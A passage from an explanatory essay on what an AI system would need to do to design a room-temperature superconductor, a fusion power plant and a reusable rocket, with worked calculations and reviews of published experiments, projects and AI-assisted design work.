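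According to Prasankumar and colleagues, papers that predict new superconductors often show that a material is dynamically stable but seldom properly compare its energy with that of competing structures, which takes far more computing. They think the energy problem more often prevents people from making the material. Many predicted compounds have competing structures with almost the same energy, so a chemist who mixes the right elements may get the wrong crystal. They give the example of Mg2IrH6, a hydride of magnesium and iridium, which theorists predict has a high Tc at ambient pressure but nobody has managed to make.

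A language model can now produce a candidate of this kind too. *AI-Guided Computational Design of a Room-Temperature, Ambient-Pressure Superconductor Candidate* (Ding, 2026) presents Grokene, a sheet derived from graphene and found in a search using a large language model. The calculations give an average phonon frequency of about 1,650 K and a Tc of about 325 K. To get that Tc from that frequency, the Allen-Dynes formula with m at 0.1 requires a coupling of about 3.8, close to the largest that anyone has observed. Ding also acknowledges that the observable transition would come at a lower temperature in a sheet this thin. The paper reports only calculations, so Grokene meets the specification on paper but has no physical validation, and it may not be possible to make.

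### Making and measuring

The most famous attempt to automate making new materials is the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In 2023 its creators reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products from their X-ray patterns. When a recipe failed, the system tried another.

After examining the X-ray patterns, Leeman and colleagues argued in 2024 that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. In their view, many of the products were known compounds in which different atoms share the same positions at random, and the software had misidentified them as new compounds with every atom in its own place. The same year, Cheetham and Seshadri found little evidence that GNoME's crystals were at once new, credible and useful. *Generating is not discovering* (2026) cites both critiques,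 along with an author correction to the A-Lab work that *Nature* published in January 2026.

The A-Lab robots clearly made something, but there was a dispute about what it was. An AI that runs its own laboratory and also interprets the results can misinterpret them just as the discoverers of LK-99 did, and much faster. *Generating is not discovering* proposes a safeguard for superconductors, a physics-based check whose rules are fixed in advance. It calibrates the check on six known superconductors and one material that should fail.

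AI-guided searches have produced a few real superconductors. *Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Kagome Superconductors YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2* (2025) reports two, both compounds of ruthenium and boron with yttrium or lutetium. SciTechDaily's *The Search for Room Temperature Superconductors Just Got a Huge AI Boost* describes how the SuperC consortium found them. Machine learning screened huge numbers of element combinations, physicists did detailed calculations on the best candidates, and a team at Rice University made the materials and confirmed that they superconduct. According to SciTechDaily, researchers had predicted only about 20 of the more than 7,000 known superconductors from theory, so two more is a respectable addition.

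Their critical temperatures are low, at about 0.81 K and 0.95 K according to CHIP's *Naukowcy mają się cieszyć, czy bać?* (2026). Both are lower than mercury's, measured in 1911, and room temperature is more than 300 times higher. SuperC hopes to find a room-temperature superconductor by 2033. Its two compounds are good evidence that the method can find superconductors, but they are no evidence that it can find any with high critical temperatures.

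The best predictions so far came from hydride research, mostly without machine learning. Song and colleagues used CALYPSO, a program that searches for low-energy crystal structures, to predict their compound of lanthanum, scandium and hydrogen before anyone made it. They calculated a Tc of 296 K at 250 gigapascals and later measured up to 298 K at 260 gigapascals. If the measurement is confirmed, this is about as close to designing a superconductor as anyone has come. Even with the prediction, about ten attempts between 200 and 250 gigapascals gave no improvement over older hydrides, so the team raised the pressure.

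An AI would have to do the same thing at ambient pressure, where the right crystal is harder to hold together. Prasankumar and colleagues want theorists to predict how to make a material as well as its properties, and experimenters to report their failures so that the models improve. Investors seem willing to fund this kind of work. *Generating is not discovering* lists funding of $300 million for the start-up Periodic Labs in September 2025 and $450 million for another, CuspAI, in July 2026. A team at Tulane University also has $750,000 in public money from the Genesis Mission and nine months to show that AI can speed up the search.

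An AI might also start from an existing superconductor and improve it. Prasankumar and colleagues discuss several ways to do this, including adding impurities, stretching thin films and stacking different materials. One nickel compound superconducts at about 80 K under 14 gigapascals of pressure. When thin films of it are grown on a slightly mismatched crystal, which compresses them sideways, they begin to superconduct at about 20 to 45 K at ambient pressure. Researchers can rarely predict how much such a treatment will help, so an AI that could predict this would have an advantage.

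The 151 K record came from a treatment of this kind. Hg-1223 has the same chemical formula before and after the pressure release, but its Tc differs by 18 K. A design package for a superconductor would therefore have to include more than a formula. For Hg-1223, it would also have to give the pressure, the release temperature and the release rate.

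## What would an AI have to do to design a fusion power plant?

An AI would have to design a machine that keeps a gas at more than 100 million degrees, and a power station around it that turns the heat into electricity, makes its own fuel and runs for years. Nobody has yet shown that one plant can do all of these things at once. But physicists already know which fuel to use and roughly how hot it must be, so the AI wouldn't need to discover a new material, as it would for the superconductor.

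### The fuel and the triple product

Most fusion projects plan to use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When their nuclei collide fast enough, they fuse into a helium nucleus, also called an alpha particle, and release a neutron. The alpha particle carries 3.5 million electronvolts of energy and the neutron carries 14.1 million, or 80% of the total (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021, *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*).

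The nuclei repel each other because both have a positive charge, and only great heat makes them move fast enough to fuse. At such temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have lost their electrons. The usual container is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber whose magnets keep the plasma off the walls. The magnets also hold the charged alpha particles, which heat the rest of the fuel. Neutrons have no charge, so they fly straight out.

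Every plasma leaks heat. Physicists describe the leak by the energy confinement time, which is how long the plasma would take to lose all its heat at its present rate of loss. Multiplying this time by the density and the temperature gives the triple product, the most common single measure of how close a plasma is to useful fusion. Wurzel and Hsu calculate that an idealised plasma needs a triple product of at least 2.9 × 10^21 keV s/m³ to ignite, meaning that the alpha particles alone keep it hot. One kiloelectronvolt (keV) corresponds to a temperature of about 11.6 million degrees Celsius.

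Suppose a plasma has 10^20 nuclei per cubic metre, about 250,000 times thinner than air, and a temperature of 15 keV, or about 174 million degrees. Density times temperature is then 1.5 × 10^21, so the plasma must hold its heat for 2 seconds to reach a triple product of 3 × 10^21.

You can check this by adding up the heat. Each cubic metre of the plasma contains about 0.72 megajoules, so with a confinement time of 2 seconds it leaks 0.36 megawatts (MW). It also radiates about 0.02 MW as X-rays. The alpha particles supply about 0.38 MW, just enough to cover both losses. If the confinement time were only 1 second, the leak would double and outside heaters would have to supply the missing 0.36 MW. The plasma would still produce about five times as much fusion power as the heaters put in, so a plant doesn't strictly need ignition.

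A designer can accept half the density in return for twice the confinement time, but can't trade away temperature in the same way. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) gives the example of MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in the US. Its triple product exceeded 10^21, which would be more than enough for fusion power to match the heating power at the right temperature, but its fuel reached only 2.6 keV, which is much too cool. Fuel can also be too hot. TFTR, an American tokamak, set the tokamak record for the triple product in 1996 with fuel above 40 keV, but a year later JET, a European tokamak in England, produced more fusion power for each unit of heating power with a lower triple product. An AI that only maximised the triple product could therefore design a bad power plant.

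### Plasma gain and plant gain

Plasma gain is the fusion power divided by the heating power that goes into the plasma. It leaves out the electricity lost in the heaters and the heat the turbines don't convert to electricity. Plant gain, which accounts for both losses, is the electricity the plant sells divided by the electricity it uses to run itself.

Take a plant that puts 100 MW of heat into its plasma and has a plasma gain of 10:

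| Step | Power |
|---|---|
| Heating that reaches the plasma | 100 MW |
| Fusion power, at a gain of 10 | 1,000 MW |
| Total heat, since the heating power comes out again too | 1,100 MW |
| Electricity, if turbines convert 40% of the heat | 440 MW |
| Electricity for the heaters, if they are 40% efficient | 250 MW |
| Electricity left over | 190 MW |

The plant must also run its pumps, its control systems and the refrigerators that cool its magnets, so it would sell less than 190 MW. Even at a plasma gain of 10, more than half of the electricity goes back into the heaters.

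Wurzel and Hsu's 2021 paper gives a formula for this:

Plant gain = a × b × (Q + 1) − 1

Here Q is the plasma gain, a is the efficiency of turning heat into electricity and b is the efficiency of the heaters. In the example, 0.4 × 0.4 × 11 − 1 = 0.76, which is 190 divided by 250. At these efficiencies, the plant gain falls to zero when Q is 5.25, so a machine that produced five times its heating power would generate no surplus electricity.

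A designer can also use the formula to look for improvements. Doubling the plasma gain to 20 raises the surplus from 190 MW to 590 MW. Wurzel and Hsu give 70% as a typical efficiency for heating a magnetically confined plasma. Heaters that efficient would draw only 143 MW and raise the surplus from 190 MW to 297 MW without any change to the plasma. Wurzel and Hsu's rule of thumb is that the plasma gain times the heater efficiency should be at least 10. A tokamak then needs a plasma gain of about 20, and a laser machine, whose lasers are only about 10% efficient, needs about 100.

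### Problems outside the plasma

A design with an excellent plasma gain would still leave at least five problems unsolved. An AI might quickly solve the ones that depend mostly on better design, but solving the others would require running real machines for years.

The first problem is fuel. Tritium decays with a half-life of about 12 years, so almost none exists in nature and the plant has to make its own. Designers plan to surround the plasma with a blanket, a thick layer containing lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when neutrons hit it. Each fusion uses up one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, but the steel in the walls absorbs some of the neutrons, so designers add a material such as lead or beryllium, whose nuclei can release two neutrons when one hits them. A plant with 1,000 MW of fusion power burns about 56 kg of tritium in a year of continuous running, so even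 a blanket that made just 5% too little would leave the plant short by nearly 3 kg a year.

The same blanket has to carry the neutrons' heat to the turbines. *Nuclear fusion is the tech that could power AI* (Becker, 2025) reports that nobody has built a full-scale blanket. An AI could do a lot of the design work, because software can already calculate where neutrons go and how many nuclei they will hit. It is much harder to calculate how much tritium will get stuck in the pipes and walls over ten years.

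Solving the problem of neutron damage depends much more on long experiments. Neutrons knock atoms out of place in the chamber wall, and the physicist Paul Springer told Becker that materials become "porous and fluffy". An AI could propose a better alloy, and simulations could rule out many bad ones, but someone would still have to expose the remaining candidates to the right kind of neutrons for years. Becker reports that no facility for such tests exists. An AI might design one, which would be useful but would not provide the test results.

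The heat that the neutrons don't carry is also a problem. In the example above, the alpha particles carry 200 MW and the heaters add 100 MW, and all 300 MW must leave through the inner surfaces of the machine. Much of it tends to land on a narrow strip. Better design can help a lot by changing the shape of the magnetic field or the angle of the tiles. Existing tokamaks can test some of these ideas in pulses that last seconds, though not at the power of a full plant.

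Maintenance depends partly on the plant's layout. The damaged parts of a tokamak sit inside a ring of magnets, and robots have to replace them because neutrons make the machine radioactive. A good designer can leave room for the robots, but no one will know which parts break most often until the plant runs. Time lost to repairs greatly affects cost, the last of the five problems, because a plant that runs 40% of the time sells half as much electricity as one that runs 80% of the time and costs about the same to build. An AI can reduce the cost of the steel and magnets on paper, but it can only guess what repairs will cost before a plant has operated.

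An AI's design package would need manufacturing instructions good enough to prevent mistakes like one at ITER, an experimental tokamak in the south of France and the largest fusion project. Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* describes how ITER's engineers found leaks in 2021 in the cooling pipes of a heat shield. Bending and welding had left stress in the pipes, and the silver-plating process had left traces of chlorine. Together these caused cracks up to 2.2 mm deep. ITER decided to replace all 23 km of pipe with unplated steel and had to lift an installed section of the reactor out of its pit. Nothing was wrong with the plasma physics, and probably only people who have plated a lot of pipes would know about the chlorine.

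### Where the projects stand

By late 2026 no project had sold electricity from fusion, and only one machine, the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, had achieved a plasma gain above 1. NIF fires 192 laser beams into a small metal container, producing X-rays that crush a capsule of deuterium and tritium. It opened in 2009, and on 5 December 2022 it first produced more fusion energy than its lasers delivered. Its record, set in April 2025, is 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ of laser energy, a gain of 4.13.

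Better capsule design contributed to NIF's progress. The Russian technology site iXBT explains in *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026) that the capsule's carbon shell contains some tungsten, which protects the fuel from heating too early. In the old design the tungsten formed a layer with sharp edges, and simulations suggested that these edges made the shell mix with the fuel. The amount of tungsten now rises and falls gradually. Two shots with the new capsules released up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the closest comparable shot with the old design, and one of them produced 8.6 MJ. An AI could plausibly make this kind of improvement, because engineers can change one thing, simulate it and fire a shot.

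NIF is nowhere near a power plant, and its designers never intended it to be one. Becker reports that the lasers draw roughly 100 times as much energy from the grid as they deliver, so the record shot returned only about 4% of the energy used. Converted to electricity at 40% efficiency, the shot's 8.6 MJ would yield slightly less than one kilowatt-hour. A plant would need to fire 5 to 20 times a second, according to OKDiario's *California fires the world’s largest energy laser at a target*, but NIF had achieved ignition only ten times by October 2025.

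Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a Massachusetts company, is building a small tokamak called SPARC. It can be small because its magnets are very strong. Their superconducting tape is a cuprate, from the same family as the record holder Hg-1223. In 2025 CFS expected to complete SPARC in 2026. At the end of July 2026 the company's chief executive said SPARC was about 80% complete and gave no new date, according to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. A month later Shankland (2026), writing for the company in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, said SPARC would start operating "in coming months". volny.centrum.cz's *Harmonogram fúzního reaktoru* gives 2027 as the year SPARC should prove itself.

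SPARC has a good chance of exceeding a gain of 1, because its designers are aiming for more than 10 and have already tested 13 of its main magnets. But it has no blanket, and Becker reports that it can run for at most about 30 seconds before its magnets overheat. Alberto Loarte, who heads ITER's science division, told Becker that fusion experiments take 10 to 15 years to get close to their best performance. If that applied to SPARC, it would approach its best in the late 2030s at the earliest, but CFS plans to have its first power plant, ARC, on the grid in the early 2030s.

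ITER should produce ten times its heating power, but it will never generate electricity. Its first target dates were in the mid-2010s, but the start of experiments later slipped to 2025 and then to 2034. Sözcü reports that the latest delay adds about €5 billion to the cost. Construction is now going better. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that workers installed the sixth of the tokamak's nine sections in July, almost six months ahead of the revised schedule. By October Europe had completed its last section of the vacuum vessel, according to the same outlet's *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026).

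Helion, a company in Washington state, has made the boldest promises. In 2021 it announced that its prototype, Polaris, would demonstrate net electricity in 2024, but this didn't happen. In February 2026 it reported that Polaris had fused deuterium and tritium and reached 150 million degrees, according to OKDiario's *Hasta 175 millones de dólares para fabricar chips en casa*. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found that the company had weakened its goal for Polaris from "net electricity" to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", a goal it could meet even if the machine used more electricity than it produced. Helion had also removed from its website a prediction that its first plant, Orion, would produce electricity by 2028. An executive said Orion would not reach its full 50 MW that year.

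Helion wants to avoid turbines by having its plasma expand against a magnetic field, which pushes current directly back into the machine's capacitors. If this works efficiently, Helion needs far less plasma gain than a tokamak. Suppose a pulse uses 100 units of electricity, 90 reach the plasma, and the plasma gain is only 0.5. Fusion then adds 45 units, and recovering 95% of the resulting 135 units gives about 128, a surplus of 28. Halving both losses would raise the surplus to 39. In UA.News' *Helion receives $175M for semiconductors and $50M in investment*, Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, says that halving the losses in the power electronics could double a system's output, which is possible if the surplus is small to begin with.

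Neuhauser reports doubts from two plasma physicists. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Helion's Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. Helion also needs the fuel nuclei to stay much hotter than the electrons around them, and Karl Lackner thinks they won't. Helion replies that it can recover energy more efficiently than past estimates suggest, and before the hot nuclei cool. It publishes much less than its competitors, so outsiders can't easily check who is right. An AI that presented a design without the important numbers should not get credit for it until the machine worked.

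China probably spends more on fusion than any single company. Power Magazine estimates China's public and government-directed investment at $6.5 billion to $13 billion, compared with the $4 billion CFS has raised. It also reports that Chinese officials want an industrial prototype by 2035. In January 2025 the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported that its EAST tokamak had held a plasma for 1,066 seconds. That is good evidence about steady operation, but EAST doesn't burn tritium, so it can't test a blanket or the neutron damage a plant would suffer.

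### What AI has done so far

AI has been most successful at controlling plasmas in machines that people had already built. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues from Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network to control the plasma in TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. The network learned in a simulator through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns from a score. It then controlled the real machine, adjusting the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It produced several plasma shapes and held two separate plasmas in the chamber at once. Engineers normally design a set of separate controllers for this job. Replacing them with one network was an engineering achievement, but people still chose the shapes and decided how to score the results.

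Another use is to prevent instabilities. A tokamak plasma can suddenly lose its confinement and release its energy onto the walls, an event called a disruption. One common cause is a tear in the magnetic field. Seo, Kim and colleagues worked on this problem at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (2024). They trained one network on past experiments to predict tears, and a second to adjust the heating beams and the plasma's shape to keep the pressure high without causing a tear. Again people set the goal and the acceptable risk. The method also needs a record of past failures, which tokamaks that have run for decades can provide but an unbuilt plant can't.

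Google DeepMind announced in October 2025 that it would work with CFS. Its researchers use TORAX, a fast plasma simulator they wrote, to look for good ways to run SPARC before it starts operating. This is closer to design, because the search covers how much fuel to inject, how to heat the plasma and how to spread the exhaust heat. But CFS's engineers had already fixed the size of the machine, its magnets and its walls.

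AI comes closest to designing a fusion machine in work on stellarators. A stellarator is a relative of the tokamak with complicated, twisted magnets, so its plasma needs no large current of its own and is less prone to disruptions. There are too many possible shapes to try by hand, and people were using computers to choose among them long before modern AI. In 2025 the German company Proxima Fusion released ConStellaration, a collection of more than 150,000 simulated plasma shapes for training AI systems, along with three design problems whose answers a computer can score automatically.

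| Case | What people specified | What the AI chose |
|---|---|---|
| TCV | The machine, the plasma shapes and the score | Coil voltages |
| DIII-D | The machine, the goal and the acceptable risk of a tear | Heating power and plasma shape during a pulse |
| SPARC | The whole machine and the limits on its use | Ways to operate it |
| ConStellaration | The desired properties and the constraints | The outer surface of the plasma |

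The stellarator problems are much more like the engineering test than the other problems are, because the AI starts from the desired performance and works back to a shape. But the answer is only a surface, with no blanket, exhaust system or way for a robot to get inside. There seems to be no public example, up to the end of 2026, of an AI designing a blanket, a full set of magnets or any other major part of a fusion plant without people first choosing its basic form.

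The closest thing to a complete design still comes from people. In June 2026 Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced five peer-reviewed papers on the physics of ARC, with 58 co-authors. The researchers calculate that about 1,100 MW of fusion power will give 400 MW of net electricity, roughly twice what the plant in the worked example would produce from slightly less fusion power. They used advanced simulation software, as an AI presumably would, and identify where they still need data from SPARC. The papers cover only the physics. CFS employs more than 1,000 people, many of whom work on everything else, and an AI designing the whole plant would have to do their work too.

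## What would an AI have to do to design a reusable rocket?

An AI would have to design a rocket that can carry a useful load despite the added weight of everything it needs to return. The rocket would also have to come back in good enough condition to fly again cheaply.

### The weight of coming back

A rocket speeds up by throwing exhaust backward. The rocket equation gives the change in speed it gets from burning its propellant, which is the fuel plus the oxygen to burn it:

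Change in speed = v × ln(m0 / m1)

Here v is the speed of the exhaust, m0 is the rocket's mass before the burn, m1 is its mass afterwards and ln is the natural logarithm. Getting to orbit takes a bit more than 9 km/s, including losses to gravity and air. With exhaust at 3 km/s, m0 must be at least 20 times m1, so propellant makes up 95% of the rocket, leaving 5% for the tanks, engines and payload. Engineers make this easier with staging. A large first stage, the booster, drops away when its tanks are nearly empty, and a smaller upper stage carries the payload to orbit.

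Suppose the booster weighs 25 tonnes empty and must change its speed by 2 km/s to get home. The mass ratio is e^(2/3), or about 1.95, so the booster must weigh almost 49 tonnes when it starts its return. About 24 tonnes of that is propellant that can't be used to accelerate the payload.

Keeping 24 tonnes of propellant for the return reduces the payload by much less than 24 tonnes. Suppose the booster lifts off with 395 tonnes of propellant, and the upper stage weighs 5 tonnes empty, holds 90 tonnes of propellant and expels exhaust at 3.4 km/s. If the booster burns all its propellant on the way up, this rocket can take 20 tonnes to an orbit that requires 9.2 km/s. If it keeps 24 tonnes for the return, the payload falls to about 16.4 tonnes, a loss of 18%. The full penalty would be a little larger, because a throwaway booster doesn't need landing legs or steering fins.

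Each tonne held back in the booster reduces the payload by only about 150 kg. A tonne of heat shield or landing propellant on the upper stage goes all the way to orbit, so it reduces the payload by a full tonne. This is a large part of why most companies that reuse boosters still throw the upper stage away.

### Landing the booster

Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) describes how the Chinese rocket Zhuque-3 landed its booster in August 2026. The stages separated 137 seconds after liftoff. The booster turned around, fired its engines to slow down before it reached thicker air, glided under control, fired them again to land, and extended its legs.

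Restarting the engines for each of those firings is difficult because the propellant can slosh away from the pipes and the booster may be falling tail first at supersonic speed. On the 13th test flight of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, only five of the 13 engines needed for landing started and the booster hit the sea hard, according to Sibnet.ru's *SpaceX провела испытательный полет корабля Starship*.

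The engines also have to throttle, or run at less than full thrust. The rocket in the example weighs about 530 tonnes at liftoff, so if it has nine engines, each needs a thrust of about 750 kilonewtons (kN). Zhuque-3's engines can throttle down to 40%. At that setting, a single engine in the example would still produce 300 kN, which is more than the empty booster's weight of 245 kN. The booster therefore can't hover, and it has to reach zero speed just as it reaches the ground, or it will start going up again.

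Timing is therefore very tight. At full thrust one engine slows the booster by about 20 m/s every second, so a booster falling at 250 m/s must light it around 1,550 metres up. If the engine lights half a second late, the booster hits the ground at about 70 m/s. Designers can plan the landing for less than full thrust, which leaves the guidance computer some thrust in reserve, but the longer burn uses more propellant, which again reduces the payload.

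### Heat and wear

An upper stage returns from orbit at about 7.6 km/s. Per kilogram, it has roughly 14 times as much kinetic energy as a booster returning at 2 km/s, and nearly all of that energy turns into heat. Cardenas and Donaldson (2025) report in *SpaceX launches Starship megarocket on successful test flight* that Musk considers a fully reusable heat shield the toughest task for Starship. He pointed out that the Space Shuttle's heat shield took nine months to refurbish between flights.

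Boosters wear out as well. Metal suffers from fatigue, in which small cracks grow under repeated loads even though no single load would break the part. Every firing badly strains the engine wall, which has burning gas on one side and very cold fuel on the other. LandSpace, the company that makes Zhuque-3, took all nine engines off its recovered booster, replaced or tightened some fasteners and fired the engines again, according to Global Times' *All 9 recovered engines from China's Zhuque-3 reusable rocket pass acceptance tests*. Jiao Yamin, who plans this work, said the hardest decision was how much to inspect, because only real flight data can show which parts must be opened and what condition is still good enough to fly. An AI could estimate an inspection schedule, but it would need data from flights to correct it.

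The schedule matters because reuse is meant to save money. LandSpace says the booster makes up about 70% of the cost of building a Zhuque-3. If a booster flew ten times and needed no repairs, the hardware for each flight would cost 37% as much as a new rocket (7% for the booster and 30% for a new upper stage). Flying the booster a thousand times would only bring this down to about 30%, so going much lower would require reusing the upper stage too.

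### Who has done it

SpaceX's Falcon 9 has launched over 700 times since 2010 (Ya Libnan, *SpaceX Starship returns to landing pad from orbit*, 2026), and the company had landed boosters 532 times by November 2025 (Wicho, *Blue Origin consigue recuperar la primera etapa de su cohete New Glenn*, 2025). That month, Blue Origin became the second company to land an orbital booster, and it has since reflown one (Weitering, *On this day in space! Nov. 23, 2015*). In July 2026, China caught a Long March-10B booster in a net at sea. A month later, Zhuque-3 made the first Chinese landing on legs.

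| Rocket | Booster | Upper stage |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9 | Lands and flies again routinely | Thrown away |
| New Glenn (Blue Origin) | Landed in 2025, since reflown | Thrown away |
| Long March-10B | Recovered in July 2026 | Thrown away |
| Zhuque-3 | Landed in August 2026; engines refired on the ground but not reflown | Thrown away |
| Starship | Older version caught and reflown; newer version not yet recovered | Caught for the first time in November 2026 |

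Starship is the only one of these rockets designed to have both stages recovered. Its 15th flight, on 13 November 2026, put 26 satellites into orbit. The upper stage circled the Earth 14 times before the mechanical arms of its launch tower caught it. SpaceX had also planned to catch the booster, but the booster aborted its approach and exploded just above the sea, according to Engadget's *SpaceX successfully catches Starship after launch for the first time* (2026). SpaceX has therefore never recovered both stages from one mission, and Ya Libnan reports that the heat shield is not yet fully reusable.

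### A design that could be recall

A good design for a reusable booster would be fairly weak evidence of engineering ability, since the AI could have read about Falcon 9 thousands of times. A short Xinhua news report gives Zhuque-3's length and diameter, its stainless steel body, the number of engines and their throttle range. It also explains that the methane tank is above the oxygen tank to keep the rocket balanced. An AI could look very competent by putting these details into a design.

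Companies don't publish their detailed drawings, so an AI that delivered a full design package would still have had to do a lot of the work itself. But a judge might struggle to tell which parts it hadn't copied.

A better test would ask for something nobody has managed, such as an upper stage that returns from orbit and flies again within a week without a single new heat-shield tile. SpaceX is still modifying its tiles. For Flight 15 it added extra fasteners and a curved tile design over much of the vehicle, according to The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Targets Nov. 13 for Starship Flight 15 Double Catch* (2026). A customer could also set a maximum cost per flight. LandSpace hopes to get below $3,000 per kilogram, and an AI that had to deliver at half that price couldn't just copy LandSpace's design. It would have to decide how many flights each part should last and which parts to leave uninspected,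 and those decisions could be checked against the actual cost of the flights.

### What AI has designed so far

Musk didn't publish the questions behind his claims about Grok and rocket engines, but other people have published experiments that outsiders can examine. In *LLMs for Engineering*, Simonds (2025) connected language models to RocketPy, a program that simulates the flight of small rockets and has predicted the peak height of real ones to within 2%. The models chose a solid-fuel motor from a list and set the dimensions and materials of the body, nose, fins and parachutes. They saw the result of each simulated flight and could try again.

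In the first task, the rocket had to reach 3,048 metres (10,000 feet) cheaply and land gently near the launch site. In the second, it had to land as close as possible to a target 5.65 km away. It landed by parachute, so the task involved no engine restart or steering on the way down. Simonds compared the models with one person who had competed in university rocketry for several years and got ten attempts at each task.

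| Designer | Best score, altitude | Best score, landing |
|---|---|---|
| Best general language model | 75.7 (Claude 3.7) | 71.8 (o1) |
| Human competitor | 76.6 | 91.6 |
| Small model after reinforcement learning | 80.0 | 95.6 |

In the altitude task, the general models usually produced better first designs than the human but improved more slowly. Claude 3.7 didn't catch up with the human even after 30 attempts. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

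The most interesting result is in the last row, where Simonds took Qwen 2.5, a fairly weak model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it by reinforcement learning on about 3,000 simulated flights. The trained model beat the human at both tasks and landed a rocket within 12 metres of the target. This shows that a language model can become very good at a narrow design problem when a simulator can score every attempt, but there is no reason to think this one could have designed a valve. The comparison with the human isn't fair either, because the human had ten attempts rather than 3,000. The model was also given the wind and the exact scoring formula in advance, and it had practised on the same simulator used to score it.

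Pak, Barkley and colleagues (2026), in *RocketSmith*, went further and flew their designs. Their system uses a language model to run rocketry software and leaves the precise calculations to that software, partly because of what Simonds had found. Three engineers worked with the system to design four rockets around commercial solid motors, then 3D-printed them and launched them near Pittsburgh in May 2026. All four flew stably. Two carried altimeters: one reached 276 metres, compared with a predicted 339, and the other reached 479 metres, compared with a predicted 570.

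Only two of the four rockets could fly again. In one of the others, the charge that pushes out the parachute split the body. In the other, the section with the parachute never separated, and the rocket hit the ground at high speed. Both failures happened during recovery, which a rocket must survive to be reused. A flight simulator that predicts height and stability gives little warning of a weak wall or a stuck joint.

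*RocketAgent* (2026), by He, Mao and colleagues, describes a system in which a language model coordinates the preliminary design of a small part of a real liquid-fuel engine, the thrust chamber, where the propellants burn. The chamber's thrust is 500 newtons, enough to hold up a 50 kg weight and about 1/1,500 of the thrust of one engine of the booster in the example. The kerosene fuel cools the chamber wall by flowing through channels in it before burning. The system started with the mixture of kerosene and oxygen that gave the best performance, but found no cooling design that met every limit. An engineer then authorised a mixture with more fuel, the system recalculated everything that depended on it, and 8 of 70 candidate cooling designs met every limit. The system later rejected a version with five injectors because the oxygen flowed through them unevenly, and settled on four.

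This is the kind of engineering work the test is about, because a cooling problem forced a change to the performance target. But engineers approved the important changes, and nobody has built the chamber.

### Engines from written rules

The most impressive hardware comes from LEAP 71, a company in Dubai. Its software, Noyron, takes specifications such as thrust and propellant and designs an engine that a metal 3D printer can make. The first engine was made of copper, burned kerosene and produced 5 kN of thrust. Airborne Engineering, the British test site that fired it, confirms the thrust and a long burn.

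LEAP 71 later fired two 20 kN methane engines less than three weeks after setting their specifications, according to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines*. One had an ordinary bell-shaped nozzle, and the company reported that this engine burned its propellant with more than 93% efficiency. The other was an aerospike, an unusual design in which the gas flows along the outside of a spike. LEAP 71 told Davies, a trade journalist, that Noyron gets kerosene engines right the first time but doesn't quite manage that yet with methane. Aspire Space (2026) announced in March that a Chinese firm had printed a 200 kN Noyron aerospike for the upper stage of its planned reusable rocket, and that the engine would be fired later in the year. No result seems to be public yet.

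Noyron designs these engines using physics and engineering rules that people have built into it. Engineers have worked out in advance how to size a chamber or route a cooling channel, and the software applies their methods to new numbers, so nobody draws each engine by hand. This is extremely useful and may well turn out to be the best way to design engines. Press reports often describe the engines as designed by AI, as in the headline *LEAP 71's AI-Designed Rocket Engine Passes First Hot-Fire Test*, but Noyron is not a general AI that has learned engineering. It couldn't plan a fusion plant or write a letter to a supplier.

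### From a test stand to orbit

A large booster engine needs its own pumps and has to share a vehicle with eight or more others, whereas a thrust chamber on a test stand can take its propellant from the stand's pressurised tanks. CNES, the French space agency, signed a contract in June 2025 for preliminary design work on a powerful reusable engine and hopes to fire a reduced-scale prototype in 2028, according to European Spaceflight's *CNES Sets 2028 Target for Hot-Fire Test of New High-Thrust Rocket Engine* (2026). That schedule is not really comparable with the three weeks LEAP 71 needed, because the French engine is far larger and more complicated.

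The move from a hobby rocket to an orbital one is even bigger. The faster of the two rockets that Pak and colleagues measured reached 92 m/s. An object in orbit travels about 80 times as fast and has nearly 7,000 times as much energy per kilogram. Simonds's models could choose from seven motors that anyone with the right certificate can buy, but an orbital rocket needs thousands of parts that suppliers make to order. If one supplier can't weld the alloy the AI has specified, the AI has to choose another and rework everything that depends on the alloy's weight.

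Small faults can also spread from one system to another. *Blue Origin впервые испытала ступень New Glenn на стенде* (2026) describes two serious failures at Blue Origin within six weeks in 2026. In April, a leak of very cold propellant froze a hydraulic line in New Glenn's upper stage, which disturbed the engine's thrust and left a satellite in too low an orbit. An AI could have checked the stage's engine, hydraulics and plumbing separately and found nothing wrong with any of them. In May, a faulty oxygen valve in one booster engine led to an explosion that destroyed the next rocket and badly damaged the launch pad. Blue Origin expects to fly again in early 2027.

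Starship first reached orbit on its 14th flight, after several explosions, and an engine shut down early on that flight, according to The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX fires Booster 22 as Starship Flight 15 nears* (2026). SpaceX needed that many attempts even though it had already landed Falcon 9 boosters hundreds of times.

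## What would an AI have to do to design a dextrous humanoid robot?

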